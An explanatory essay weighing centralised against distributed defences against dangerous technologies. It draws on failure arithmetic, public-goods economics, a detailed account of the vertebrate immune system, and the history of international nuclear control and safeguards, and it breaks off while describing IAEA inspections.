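# Centralised and decentralised defences against dangerous technologies, and the immune-system analogy

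## What it means to centralise or distribute a defence

In a centralised defence against a dangerous technology, one body detects threats, decides on the response or controls the means of responding. In a decentralised (or distributed) defence, many separate parties detect, decide and act without needing one body's permission. Reactor inspections, vaccination programmes and antivirus software all fall between the two, and people who worry about engineered pathogens or artificial intelligence disagree about how centralised new defences should be. Some take the vertebrate immune system as their model, because it has many local defences and no central control. Others think that, for a few technologies, the only adequate defence is a central authority able to stop every misuse.

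Suppose somebody publishes instructions for making a lethal, contagious virus with equipment that a school laboratory could afford. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls this a "recipe for ruin", a simple, inexpensive procedure that a small group with a typical education could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He notes that nobody knows of one today, but he expects people will eventually find some. A city of a million people has money for one of two plans to defend itself. It can found a single agency that inspects every laboratory, screens every order of synthetic DNA and arrests anyone who starts on the recipe. Or it can spread the money over its hospitals, schools and neighbourhoods to pay for air filters, test kits, local stocks of masks, and doctors with the authority to close a building on their own judgement.

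### Four things inside one word

"Decentralised" covers four separate questions: who detects the threat, who decides how to respond, who acts, and whether the defenders differ from one another. The city's first plan centralises detection, decision and action, and its second distributes all three, but most workable arrangements are mixtures. If every hospital tests its own patients and sends the results to a city epidemiologist who alone can order a quarantine, the city has distributed detection and centralised decision. If a few hundred family doctors then carry out the order, it has distributed action too.

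*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) describes a more unusual mixture. One of its options for monitoring small laboratories without a surveillance state is a network of automatic monitors that reveal nothing to any human unless an activity meets criteria that everyone agreed on beforehand. Detection is spread across many machines, but people have already decided for all of them what counts as a threat.

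How much the defenders differ from one another is a separate matter from who holds authority, so it is easy to overlook. Suppose five hundred clinics detect, decide and act on their own, but all use the same test from the same manufacturer. A strain that the test misses gets past all five hundred. The clinics form a monoculture, a population of defenders so alike that one attack works on all of them. The test is a single point of failure (a part whose failure or capture disables the whole defence), even though nobody is in command. Conversely, one agency could run sewage sampling, DNA-order screening and hospital reporting with different staff and suppliers, which would make it central in authority but varied in method. Much of what people hope to get from decentralisation comes from variety, which an organisation chart does not show.

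### The argument against relying on one defence

The case against the single agency has five premises:

1. Dangerous technologies leave different traces, so no one way of looking finds them all.
2. A central body lacks knowledge that people on the spot have.
3. It reacts slowly, because reports must travel up and orders must travel down.
4. When it fails, it fails for everyone.
5. The power to stop any misuse is worth capturing, and attracts people who want it for other ends.

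A society with only one central defence is therefore less safe than it looks, and should give others responsibility for at least some of its protection.

The premise about traces has good support. Peterson and colleagues point out that inspectors looking for a nuclear weapons programme have large objects to watch, and that even satellites provide useful data on them. A biological weapon may need only a small laboratory and a few people. They argue that watching for such work would require roughly the monitoring of a pervasive surveillance state. An agency that is good at finding enrichment plants therefore has no particular advantage in finding viruses. This is a reason to have several kinds of detector, but one agency could own them all.

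Local knowledge and speed make a better case for local action than for purely local detection. A doctor knows which fevers are normal in her district in August, while officials in a distant office do not. If infections double every three days, a ten-day wait for permission to close a school means about ten times as many cases by the time it closes. But a central office can detect patterns that no single clinic can. If three hospitals each see one strange pneumonia, none of them will be alarmed, but someone who reads all three reports might investigate.

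If everyone relies on a single defence, then almost by definition its failure affects everyone, but that doesn't establish how often it will fail. A single agency that breaks down once a century could still be better than a mix of separate defences that lets some threats through every winter.

On capture, Peterson and colleagues argue that top-down surveillance tends towards abuse. Their example is Thinthread, a monitoring system that William Binney started while he was a senior official at the US National Security Agency. It encrypted data about individuals and unlocked them only if a judge found probable cause. The programme ended just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a similar system without the filtering and encryption eventually replaced it. This is one anecdote from writers who already distrust central solutions, but it shows how an agency can remove safeguards while keeping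 its power to monitor people. Local officials also abuse their powers, but the harm is limited to the area they control, as when a corrupt district doctor wrongly quarantines a district.

The same paper cites the illegal drug trade as evidence against central control, since decades of policing have reduced it only marginally and caused much corruption. But the example could also be used to argue for stronger central control. A society can live with a police force that misses most drug laboratories, but if missing one virus laboratory meant the end of a city, people would naturally demand a much stronger police force.

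### The argument for a central authority

A collection of local defences usually gives only partial coverage, which is not enough if a single successful attack would cause a catastrophe. Defending ninety-five out of a hundred neighbourhoods well does not help much if a virus starts in one of the other five and reaches the rest in large quantities. Nielsen describes an extreme case that he calls "dominant" recipes for ruin, procedures that are extremely hard to defend against whatever the surroundings and whatever other defences exist. His example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He finds that implausible, but he takes easily made self-replicating machines more seriously. The only protection against a dominant recipe is to stop anyone from developing it, which requires an authority that reaches everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for worldwide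 preventive policing rests on a worry of this kind.

The conclusion follows only if local defences cannot weaken the attack and the central authority achieves full coverage.

Either condition can fail. Nielsen says that whether a procedure is a recipe for ruin depends partly on its surroundings. For example, a pathogen that devastates one population does little harm to another that has immunity. Filters and vaccines might reduce the city's catastrophe to something far less severe. This hope motivates defensive acceleration, the programme of the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. An agency that catches 99 attempts in 100 also gives partial coverage.

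How far local defences can go depends on the offence–defence balance, which is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of preventing it. The idea comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a state must spend $3 million to beat a neighbour that spends $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1, and defence is cheaper. If a city needs at least $1 billion worth of filters to stop an attack from a $10,000 laboratory, the balance is 1:100,000, and attack is far cheaper.

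That ratio can change as budgets grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give the example of a country building a wall along its border. Attackers go for the gaps, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany took advantage of that in its 1940 plan. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through software flaws, extra spending on both sides at first favours the attacker, who gets better at exploiting gaps. Past a certain level it favours the defender, who begins to run out of gaps to close.

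The point about partial coverage is strongest where defences are sparse and weakens as coverage grows. It also has less bearing on authority than it seems to, because many separate groups can each build part of a defence, provided that somebody checks the whole for gaps.

### The arithmetic of many defenders

Suppose the city sets up five defences, each of which can stop an attack on its own but misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five miss the same attack is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

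Now suppose that a tenth of each defence's failures have a cause common to all five, such as a faulty reagent from a shared supplier. Each defence still misses 10% of attacks, 9% for reasons of its own and 1% because of the shared cause. The chance that all five fail is then about 0.01 + 0.09⁵, or roughly 1 in 100, which is a thousand times higher than if their failures were independent. Adding more defences of the same kind barely reduces this risk, whereas halving the shared failures halves it.

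Nuclear engineers call it common-cause failure when several defences fail at once because they share a flaw, a design, a supplier, a testing routine or an environment. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2018, reports that such failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems at commercial reactors. After a fault, plant operators often test the backup equipment or compare small parts to try to prove that the fault was isolated. The NRC objects that these efforts often ignore organisational deficiencies, such as a poor maintenance process, that could have damaged the backups too. Similarly, five clinics that use different test kits could all fail together if their staff took the same bad training course.

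Defence in depth is the standard attempt to get the benefit of multiplication. The term comes from military strategy and means using several layers of defence against one threat. In *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency describes consecutive, independent levels of protection, all of which would have to fail before anyone came to harm. The group finds the idea still sound after more than 25 years of use, but wants the levels to be more independent and more diverse. It is concerned about independence in small modular reactors, because several units may share a control room or a spent-fuel pool.

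The layers need not do the same job. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish prevention, which keeps a catastrophe from starting, from response, which stops it before it becomes global, and from resilience, which lets humanity survive it. If the layers fail 1 time in 10, 1 in 5 and 1 in 2, the whole defence fails 1 time in 100. Halving any one of those figures halves the total, as the EA Forum's entry on defence in depth explains, so there is no special reason to spend on the weakest layer unless it is also the cheapest to improve. A layered defence can still be under central command, as when a single company runs every layer of a reactor's protection.

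### The arithmetic of many holders

The calculation is very different when each party has to keep something safe. Suppose 100 laboratories each hold a stock of the virus, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of it. The chance that all of them keep control for the year is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. To reduce the total risk to the 1% of a single laboratory, each of the 100 would have to become about 100 times safer.

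| Number of parties | All defenders miss an attack (independent) | All defenders miss an attack (a tenth of failures shared) | At least one holder fails in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 55 | 2% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 100 | negligible | about 1 in 100 | 63% |

Adding defenders helps until their shared flaws limit the benefit, while adding holders always increases the risk. Similarity limits the benefit of extra defenders, but it can make failures among holders less frequent. If the laboratories' failures tend to coincide, fewer years have a failure, though each of those years is worse. A central agency facing many attackers also runs a risk that grows with their number. If it stops 99% of attempts and 100 people try, the chance that at least one gets through is again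 63%.

Economists found the same two structures in public goods, which, like flood protection, benefit everyone whether or not they paid. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two cases in which the total supply of such a good is not the sum of what people contribute. Under the weakest-link rule, the supply equals the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when many people hunt for one prize and a single success serves everybody. Holders of a dangerous virus face a weakest-link problem, since everyone's safety depends on the least careful holder. Defenders who need only one of their number to raise the alarm are closer to the best-shot case.

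Incentives work against this arithmetic. Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply best-shot goods especially badly, and that the shortfall is much milder for weakest-link goods, because anyone who slacks reduces their own protection. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this pattern. The city may therefore not keep all five defences. If the university hospital runs an excellent sequencing laboratory, the other four hospitals have a reason to close theirs, and if they do, the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 back towards 1 in 10.

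Weakest-link goods have a different incentive problem. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows that when some parties find care harder than others, enlarging the group makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on total effort, because the group is more likely to include someone who finds care easy. A larger group makes a weakest-link system less reliable, since it is also more likely to include someone who finds care hard. If all the parties are identical, their level of effort does not fall as the group grows, but the 63% figure still holds because it is based on equally careful laboratories and ordinary bad luck. Varian's remedy is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of due care and anyone who falls short of it pays for the damage. This centralises the decision about how much care is enough and leaves the care itself to the hundred laboratories.

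Some choices create both defenders and holders. A hospital that wants to develop its own test for the virus may need a sample of it. If the city gives samples to ten hospitals, it gains up to ten chances of catching an outbreak early, though effectively fewer if their tests are similar. It also takes on a yearly risk of nearly 10% that one of the hospitals starts an outbreak.

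## The vertebrate immune system and what is distributed in it

The vertebrate immune system largely deserves its reputation as a defence without central control. In *Challenges in cybersecurity*, which compares immunity with computer defence, Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues describe a system of hundreds of lymph nodes and trillions of autonomous cells. It regularly defeats microbes that neither the body nor any of its ancestors has encountered. But the body also depends on a few tissues, one type of cell that coordinates the immune response and one type that restrains it, and it can die if any of these fails.

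### One infection, step by step

Suppose a woman inhales a new strain of influenza. Most of the virus particles never reach a living cell, because mucus traps them and the tiny hairs lining her airways sweep the mucus out. A few get through and infect cells in her lungs.

Her innate immune system responds within hours to features that many microbes share, such as forms of RNA that viruses produce and healthy human cells mostly do not. Infected cells release interferons, proteins that make neighbouring cells harder to infect. Other cells swallow debris or kill cells that look infected. All these cells can act without waiting for a signal from a distant organ or identifying the virus as influenza.

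Meanwhile, dendritic cells pick up fragments of viral protein, carry them to a nearby lymph node and display them there on surface proteins called MHC (major histocompatibility complex) molecules. T cells constantly pass through the node, each with its own receptor, and only a few have one that fits a given fragment. The fit gives a T cell its first signal, but activation also requires a second, co-stimulatory signal from the dendritic cell, which normally supplies it only after detecting signs of infection. In 1987 the immunologists Jenkins and Schwartz found that a T cell that gets the first signal without the second becomes unresponsive.

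A T cell that gets both signals divides again and again. The body is copying cells that already happen to carry a receptor for the virus, rather than designing a new one. Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed this principle in 1957 and called it clonal selection. Some of the copies are killer T cells, which travel to the lungs and destroy infected cells. Others are helper T cells, which activate other immune cells, including B cells whose receptors bind the virus. The B cells multiply and mutate their receptor genes, and those that bind best leave the most descendants. These descendants release their receptors into the blood as antibodies, which stick to virus particles and block them.

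This adaptive response needs "a few days" to mobilise, according to *Immune tolerance* (2025), the scientific background to that year's Nobel Prize in medicine. Antibodies against a new virus usually take a week or two to reach high levels. Most of the new cells die after the infection, but some remain as memory cells, which respond faster if the same strain returns. Vaccines create this memory without causing the disease.

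### How random receptors cover unknown pathogens

The human genome is far too small to hold a separate gene for every receptor. Susumu Tonegawa discovered that developing B cells instead cut and join gene segments from a limited stock, and other groups soon found that T cells do the same. A T cell's receptor has two chains. To make one of them, the alpha chain, the cell joins one of 54 V segments to one of 61 J segments and randomly adds or trims DNA letters where they meet.

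The Nobel Prize background puts the number of possible T cell receptors above 10¹⁵. *The naive T-cell receptor repertoire has an extremely broad distribution* cites later estimates from 10²⁰ to 10⁶¹. Nobody could carry them all, because one T cell of each of 10¹⁵ types would weigh about 500 kg (Lythe, Callard and colleagues, 2016, *How many TCR clonotypes does a body maintain?*). An adult has about 4 × 10¹¹ T cells, of which about 10¹¹ are naive, meaning they have not yet met a fragment that fits.

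The number of different receptors on naive cells is still uncertain. Sodi, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire*, conclude that an adult has more than 100 million, with an average of about 1,000 cells for each. Lythe and colleagues' mathematical model gives a figure near 10 billion. The two figures are compatible because estimates from blood samples are lower bounds when some receptors are much more common than others.

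Even with the lower figure, the body is unlikely to lack a receptor that fits a given fragment. Suppose a random receptor has a one-in-a-million chance of fitting the fragment, the value Lythe and colleagues use for fragments of the body's own proteins. A body with R different receptors then has no match with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^R, which is roughly e^(−R/1,000,000). With a million receptors, that is 37%. With 100 million, the body would have about 100 matches on average, and the chance of having none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is negligible. The virus also has many fragments, and the body needs to recognise only some of them.

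People who use the immune system as a model borrow the idea that a defence doesn't have to predict an attack. The body makes so many random detectors that some will fit almost anything, and then multiplies the ones that do. The Nobel Prize's popular account *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025) gives the coronavirus of 2019 as an example of a new virus that existing T cells could detect. Randomness also makes the defence hard to predict. Schrom and colleagues point out that an evolving parasite cannot anticipate which of its proteins a particular host's cells will recognise.

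The calculation assumes that receptors miss independently, the same assumption that mattered for the five clinics and their test kits. MHC molecules are one reason to doubt it. If none of the woman's MHC molecules can hold a fragment, all her T cells miss it, however many receptors they have. Evolution has addressed this problem through variety between people. Each person has several of the hundreds of MHC variants in the population, so a mutation that hides a virus in one host may expose it in the next. This variety does not help a person whose own variants cannot hold the fragment.

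### What the body does centrally

All immune cells descend from stem cells in the bone marrow. Marrow is found in many bones, so an injury rarely destroys all of it, but a large dose of radiation can stop the production of immune cells everywhere at once.

T cells must also pass through the thymus, a small organ above the heart. Jacques Miller showed in 1961 that removing it from newborn mice left them severely immunodeficient. Babies born without a thymus usually die of infections in early childhood unless doctors implant thymus tissue. Lythe and colleagues cite an estimate that in adults the thymus supplies less than 10% of new T cells, and that division of existing T cells supplies the rest. The thymus is therefore a single point of failure early in life, but much less of one later, once the T cells it produced have spread through the body and can renew themselves.

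Other controls act on the whole body at once. During an infection the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, raises the body's temperature, which slows some microbes and speeds up some immune reactions. The brain and the pituitary gland also control the adrenal glands' release of cortisol, which reduces immune activity. Doctors use synthetic relatives of cortisol to suppress immunity throughout a patient's body, which is evidence that immune cells don't respond only to local conditions.

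Detection and the killing of infected cells are both very widely distributed. Decisions are also local, but fewer kinds of cell take part in them. A dendritic cell supplies or withholds the second signal, helper T cells activate other defenders, and nearby regulatory cells may stop the response. No organ reviews each case, but all these cells follow rules that come from one genome, much as Peterson and colleagues' automatic laboratory monitors share one set of criteria.

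### Restraining the defenders

Random generation inevitably produces some receptors that fit the body's own proteins. The immunologist Paul Ehrlich called the resulting danger "horror autotoxicus".

Any defence with many independent detectors has a version of this problem. Suppose each of the city's five defences, which misses 10% of attacks, also has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given week. If any one of them can trigger a quarantine, the city quarantines somebody needlessly in about 5% of weeks. With 100 such detectors, that rises to 63% of weeks. If the city requires two of the five to agree, false alarms fall to about 1 week in 1,000, but missed attacks rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,200. The body's two-signal rule makes a similar trade-off, as does the quorum sensing that Sodi and colleagues discuss, in which T cells adjust to the number of others around them.

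The thymus provides an earlier safeguard, negative selection, which removes cells that react to the body's own normal parts. The AIRE gene makes certain thymus cells produce proteins that otherwise appear only in particular tissues elsewhere in the body. New T cells that react strongly to these proteins die. People with a defective AIRE gene develop a rare disease in which the immune system attacks several hormone-producing glands. Programmers later copied negative selection in software that looks for intrusions.

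Negative selection could in principle leave holes in the repertoire, because the thymus might remove every receptor that fits a microbe whose proteins resemble human ones. Sodi and colleagues report surprisingly little experimental evidence for such holes. Their review suggests that the thymus removes fewer self-reactive T cells than textbooks imply, and that much of the restraint on these cells comes from other mechanisms.

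The best known of these is the regulatory T cell, for which Mary Brunkow, Fred Ramsdell and Shimon Sakaguchi won the 2025 Nobel Prize. Researchers in the 1970s had already proposed "suppressor" T cells, but much of the evidence was poor, and the field collapsed after sequencing showed that a stretch of DNA thought to be important for them did not exist. Sakaguchi kept working on the idea because of an earlier experiment in his laboratory. His colleagues had removed the thymus from mice three days after birth, and the mice had developed autoimmune diseases, although one might have expected only a weak immune system. T cells from healthy mice prevented the damage.

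In 1995 he identified the cells responsible. His team took helper-type T cells from healthy mice, removed those with a surface protein called CD25, and injected the rest into mice that lacked a thymus. The recipients developed inflammation of the thyroid, stomach, joints and other organs. If the researchers put the CD25 cells back soon enough, the mice stayed healthy.

Brunkow and Ramsdell came to the same cells through genetics, by studying scurfy mice, a strain whose affected males die within weeks because T cells attack their organs. They narrowed the search to about 500,000 letters of DNA containing some 20 genes, checked the genes one by one, and found the mutation, two extra letters, in the last. Healthy copies of the gene, which they named *Foxp3*, rescued the mice. In 2001 they and their collaborators showed that mutations in the human version cause IPEX, an autoimmune disease that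 kills young boys unless they receive a stem cell transplant. Two years later Sakaguchi's group found that the gene controls the development of regulatory T cells, and that adding it to ordinary helper-type T cells turned them into regulatory ones.

Regulatory cells work locally, for example by absorbing a growth factor that other T cells need. The body can lose any one of these cells without harm, but not the whole type. The Nobel Prize background concludes that the absence of this one cell type, which is controlled by one gene, is enough to cause Ehrlich's horror, the immune system attacking the body, in mice and humans. This may be the most uncomfortable fact about immunity for anyone designing a distributed defence, because the immune system has many overlapping kinds of attacking cells but a single point of failure in restraining them.

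### How immunity fails

Autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes and coeliac disease are false positives of the immune system. Schrom and colleagues note that reducing false positives often increases false negatives, and that adding layers generally makes a defence more sensitive, because each layer is another chance to block something harmless. An assessment of defence in depth that counts only missed attacks therefore leaves out the harm from false positives.

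In sepsis and cytokine storms, the immune response can kill the patient even when it attacks the right target. Immune cells at an infected site release cytokines, signalling proteins that cause inflammation and help to kill bacteria. This is useful at one site, but if many sites are infected, the cytokines build up in the bloodstream and can cause septic shock. This can happen even when every cell responds correctly to what is near it. Similarly, if a hundred hospitals each reacted sensibly to a rumour by ordering six months of masks on the same day, their combined orders could cause a shortage. Local knowledge is a reason to favour local action, but it doesn't include the size of the combined response.

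HIV attacks helper T cells, which coordinate the immune response. It enters them by binding to CD4, the surface protein that distinguishes them. A healthy adult usually has 500 to 1,500 of these cells in each microlitre of blood. Without treatment the number falls over several years, and below 200 doctors diagnose AIDS. The patient still has B cells and killer T cells, but without enough help they respond poorly, and infections that healthy people hardly notice can become fatal. Lythe and colleagues estimate that a human body contains about 200 billion naive helper-type T cells, but these are effectively a monoculture because HIV can enter all of them by the same route. The useful variety is again between people. HIV usually needs a second surface protein, CCR5, and people who inherit two defective copies of its gene resist most strains.

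A cancer cell starts as one of the body's own cells. It carries most of the normal markers, its mutations may give T cells little to recognise, and its descendants evolve under pressure from the immune system. Many tumours also attract regulatory T cells, which normally prevent autoimmunity but here protect the tumour from attack. James Allison found that blocking CTLA-4, a molecular brake on T cells, could free them to attack tumours. Drugs that do this have saved many patients, but releasing the brake often causes autoimmune side effects.

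Memory can also fail. Schrom and colleagues describe how antibodies from a first dengue or Zika infection can prevent the body from making new ones against a second dengue strain, which typically makes the disease more severe. They also warn that every signal between decentralised defenders gives parasites a chance to subvert the defence, and parasites do fake or absorb cytokines. Noise in the signalling gives the body some protection, because individual T cells vary a lot in how much signal they release, so a parasite that corrupts a few of them has little effect on the total.

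### The delay and the doubling time

Much of the delay in a first immune response is the time matching T cells take to multiply. Sodi and colleagues review studies in which between 0.1 and 500 T cells per million recognise a given fragment. Among 10¹¹ naive cells, that is between 10,000 and 50 million. Suppose, for illustration, that a useful response needs a billion matching cells and that they divide twice a day. A group of 10,000 needs about 17 doublings, or a little over eight days. A group of 50 million needs between four and five doublings, or about two days. Memory speeds up later responses partly because more matching cells are present at the start.

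The pathogen multiplies too. If it doubles every d days and the response takes L days to arrive, the pathogen grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) before then.

| Pathogen's doubling time | Growth in 2 days | Growth in 5 days | Growth in 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 4 | 32 | about 1,000 |
| 12 hours | 16 | about 1,000 | about 1 million |
| 6 hours | 256 | about 1 million | about 1 trillion |

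Real infections grow more slowly than this as they run out of cells to infect and innate defences take effect. But the table shows why crude early defences are so valuable. If interferons lengthen the doubling time from 6 hours to 12, growth over five days falls from a million-fold to a thousand-fold, the same reduction as halving the delay. A barrier that keeps out 90% of the particles reduces the infection only tenfold, and a pathogen that doubles every six hours grows tenfold in 20 hours.

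The same formula applies to an epidemic in the city of a million people. If cases double every three days, one case becomes about a million in 60 days, so a drug that takes 60 days to develop arrives too late. If filters and masks lengthen the doubling time to 12 days, there are 32 cases when the drug is ready. Quick defences that work against many threats can slow a particular threat while a defence specific to it is developed. This is a good argument for distributing the quick defences, since waiting for permission adds to the delay. It leaves open who should develop the drug.

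### Where bodies and societies differ

The cells of one body share a genome, apart from mutations and rearranged receptor genes, and only eggs and sperm pass it on. An immune cell that dies fighting an infection loses nothing in evolutionary terms, because its genes can reach the next generation only if the body survives. States and firms have no such common interest, and a company that spends heavily on safety may lose its market to one that doesn't.

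In this respect, a society is more like a herd than a body. Schrom and colleagues note that members of a population can free-ride on one another's defences, much as the city's hospitals could free-ride on the best laboratory. Anyone who wants the cooperation found inside a body has to explain what would replace the shared genome. Treaties, liability and shared ownership are candidates, but they all need somebody to enforce them.

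Natural selection favours defences that increase an animal's lifetime reproduction, rather than those that keep it alive longest. This may be why immunity declines in old age and why bodies tolerate some chronic infections. In respiratory infections such as Covid-19, people often start shedding virus before the immune reactions that cause symptoms begin. This timing is adequate for the patient's recovery but does not protect people nearby. A species can lose many individuals and continue with the survivors' genes, but there is only one Earth. The designers of NanoShield, a proposed defence against self-replicating nanotechnology, concede this point. A species of a billion animals can sustain a 1% annual death rate from infection indefinitely, but a planet-wide defence with a 1% annual chance of fatal failure would probably not last a century.

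Natural selection has also set the immune system's thresholds and use of resources according to the attacks that ancestors survived. Random receptors can fit new shapes, but the rest of the system is less flexible. T cells respond mainly to protein fragments on MHC molecules, and the adaptive response's delay of several days is tolerable because most pathogens that humans encounter do not kill within that time. Someone designing a pathogen or a self-replicating machine need not stay within those limits. Even against natural threats, the immune system is imperfectly adapted, and Schrom and colleagues note that mammals are prone to overproduce inflammatory cytokines.

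The body's methods would often be intolerable in a society. A large majority of candidate T cells die in the thymus, and killer T cells destroy infected cells without trying to cure them. A government may isolate infected citizens, but routinely sacrificing citizens would defeat the purpose of defending them.

The body's way of learning what belongs to it is also hard to transfer to a society. In 1953 Peter Medawar and his colleagues injected mouse foetuses with cells from another strain, and after birth the mice accepted skin grafts from that strain while rejecting grafts from a third. Early exposure had led their immune systems to treat foreign tissue as the body's own. Learning this early works tolerably well for bodies, because few intruders are present then and the body's proteins stay much the same for life. A society changes constantly, and if an attacker is present while a defence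 is being trained to recognise normal activity, the defence may treat the attacker as normal. Sometimes there is no visible difference between harmless and dangerous activity, as when a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory own the same equipment.

### The case for using the analogy anyway

Schrom and colleagues know most of these objections and still think the comparison worthwhile. Their main argument for decentralisation is that it helps defenders adapt faster. Attackers update their methods more often than defenders do, because a parasite goes through many generations in one host's lifetime and a computer attacker can privately test many attacks before launching the best. A population of B and T cells narrows the gap because it evolves during the infection itself. The argument requires that defenders vary, that somebody can tell which variants are working, and that the good ones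 spread quickly, but it doesn't require a shared genome. Firms could meet those conditions if they were willing to share information about attacks.

They respond to the difference between evolution and design by arguing that engineers have less freedom than people think. Programmers rarely start from nothing, because new software has to work with old software, so they modify existing parts much as evolution does. This is a fair description of computing, and it weakens the claim that lessons from an evolved system cannot apply to an engineered one. It does not address the problem of conflicting interests or the fact that there is only one Earth.

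Schrom and colleagues do, however, suggest that spending on defence should depend above all on how severe and how probable the worst attacks are. They say that a 1% chance of a common cold may be acceptable, while a 1% chance of a compromised control system in a nuclear reactor is not. In experiments with roundworms, deadly infections caused defences with biological drawbacks to evolve, but mild infections did not. Worm populations evolve these defences through deaths from infection, whereas people would have to estimate the danger beforehand, which Schrom and colleagues admit is notoriously difficult in cybersecurity.

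Several of the same researchers make a more modest case in Nautilus' *Mother Nature's 7 Lessons for a Safer World* (2023). They list problems that any defence faces, such as deception, friendly fire, collateral damage and deciding how small a threat to ignore, and treat the immune system as a source of solutions to try. They add that human engineers can experiment without waiting for natural selection. Some of their advice goes against purely local defence. They argue that much of defence is a weakest-link problem, so a rich country may protect itself better by sending vaccines to poorer countries than by giving its own people a fourth booster. Reis and La Cava take a similar attitude in *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025), where they apply immune principles to AI but acknowledge that the fields do not correspond one to one.

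Used in this way, the analogy helps by suggesting mechanisms and reminding designers to plan for false alarms and restraint as well as detection. It is much weaker as evidence that a society could do without central institutions, because the body has several central components of its own and its parts share interests to a degree that no society can assume.

The difference matters most in practice for variety. The genome makes every developing T cell shuffle its receptor genes, and no cell gains by copying its neighbour's receptor. Schrom and colleagues point out that economic and logistical pressures in the technology market favour standardisation. Five hundred clinics left to themselves may well all buy the cheapest test. To get the kind of variety that protects a body, the city might have to require clinics to use different tests, or pay some of them to do so.

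## Nuclear safeguards as central control of one technology

Nuclear weapons are the best existing case for central control of a dangerous technology. One international agency checks what most of the world's states do with their nuclear material, and far fewer states have the bomb than people once feared. The earliest plans were much more centralised than today's system.

### The plan for an international owner

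In January 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, how the world might control atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons offered no prospect of security if it relied on inspectors alone.

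The consultants' main reason was rivalry between nations. Reactors and bombs require largely the same work, so a nation that owns nuclear plants can turn them to making bombs. Each nation would suspect the others of doing so, which would give it a reason to cheat too. Inspectors would have to work out what the owners of every plant intended. Guarding a single uranium enrichment plant of the kind then in use would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and accounts. The consultants doubted that able scientists would accept such dreary work. They also thought that an agency with only police duties would fall behind technically and fail to recognise new kinds of plant.

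The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant, leaving harmless research to nations. This would make violations much easier to recognise. Under a simple ban on weapons, a uranium mine is legal, and inspectors must find out where the ore goes. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, whatever its purpose.

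The plan depended on the fact that uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and that rich deposits occur only in special geological conditions. Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Thorium can also yield a nuclear explosive, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process.

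Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power could veto them. He said that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for long debates. He also wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, which would have limited what any one country could seize.

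Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days after Baruch presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first, setting up controls afterwards and keeping the veto. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the next six months as a debate in name only. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's proposals and two abstained, including the Soviet Union, which could block them in the Security Council.

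Better terms might not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later judgement that Stalin would never have abandoned it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list seven proposals for international control between July 1944 and June 1946, none of which led to an international owner. Whichever side disarmed or opened its borders first would have been exposed if the other cheated. The Authority was meant to remove that danger, but both sides had to accept the danger before the Authority could exist. Any proposal for a new global central authority, such as Bostrom's, faces the same difficulty.

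### How safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, resembles the arrangement the consultants had rejected. Nations own the mines and plants, and inspectors check them. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom), which promise to pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Any member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

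A state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the declaration. For each part of a plant, inspectors take the opening stock, add receipts, subtract shipments, and compare the result with what is there. They count and weigh items, analyse samples, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. They don't have to check everything. If each of five independent checks has a 50% chance of finding a gross discrepancy, the chance that at least one finds it is about 97%.

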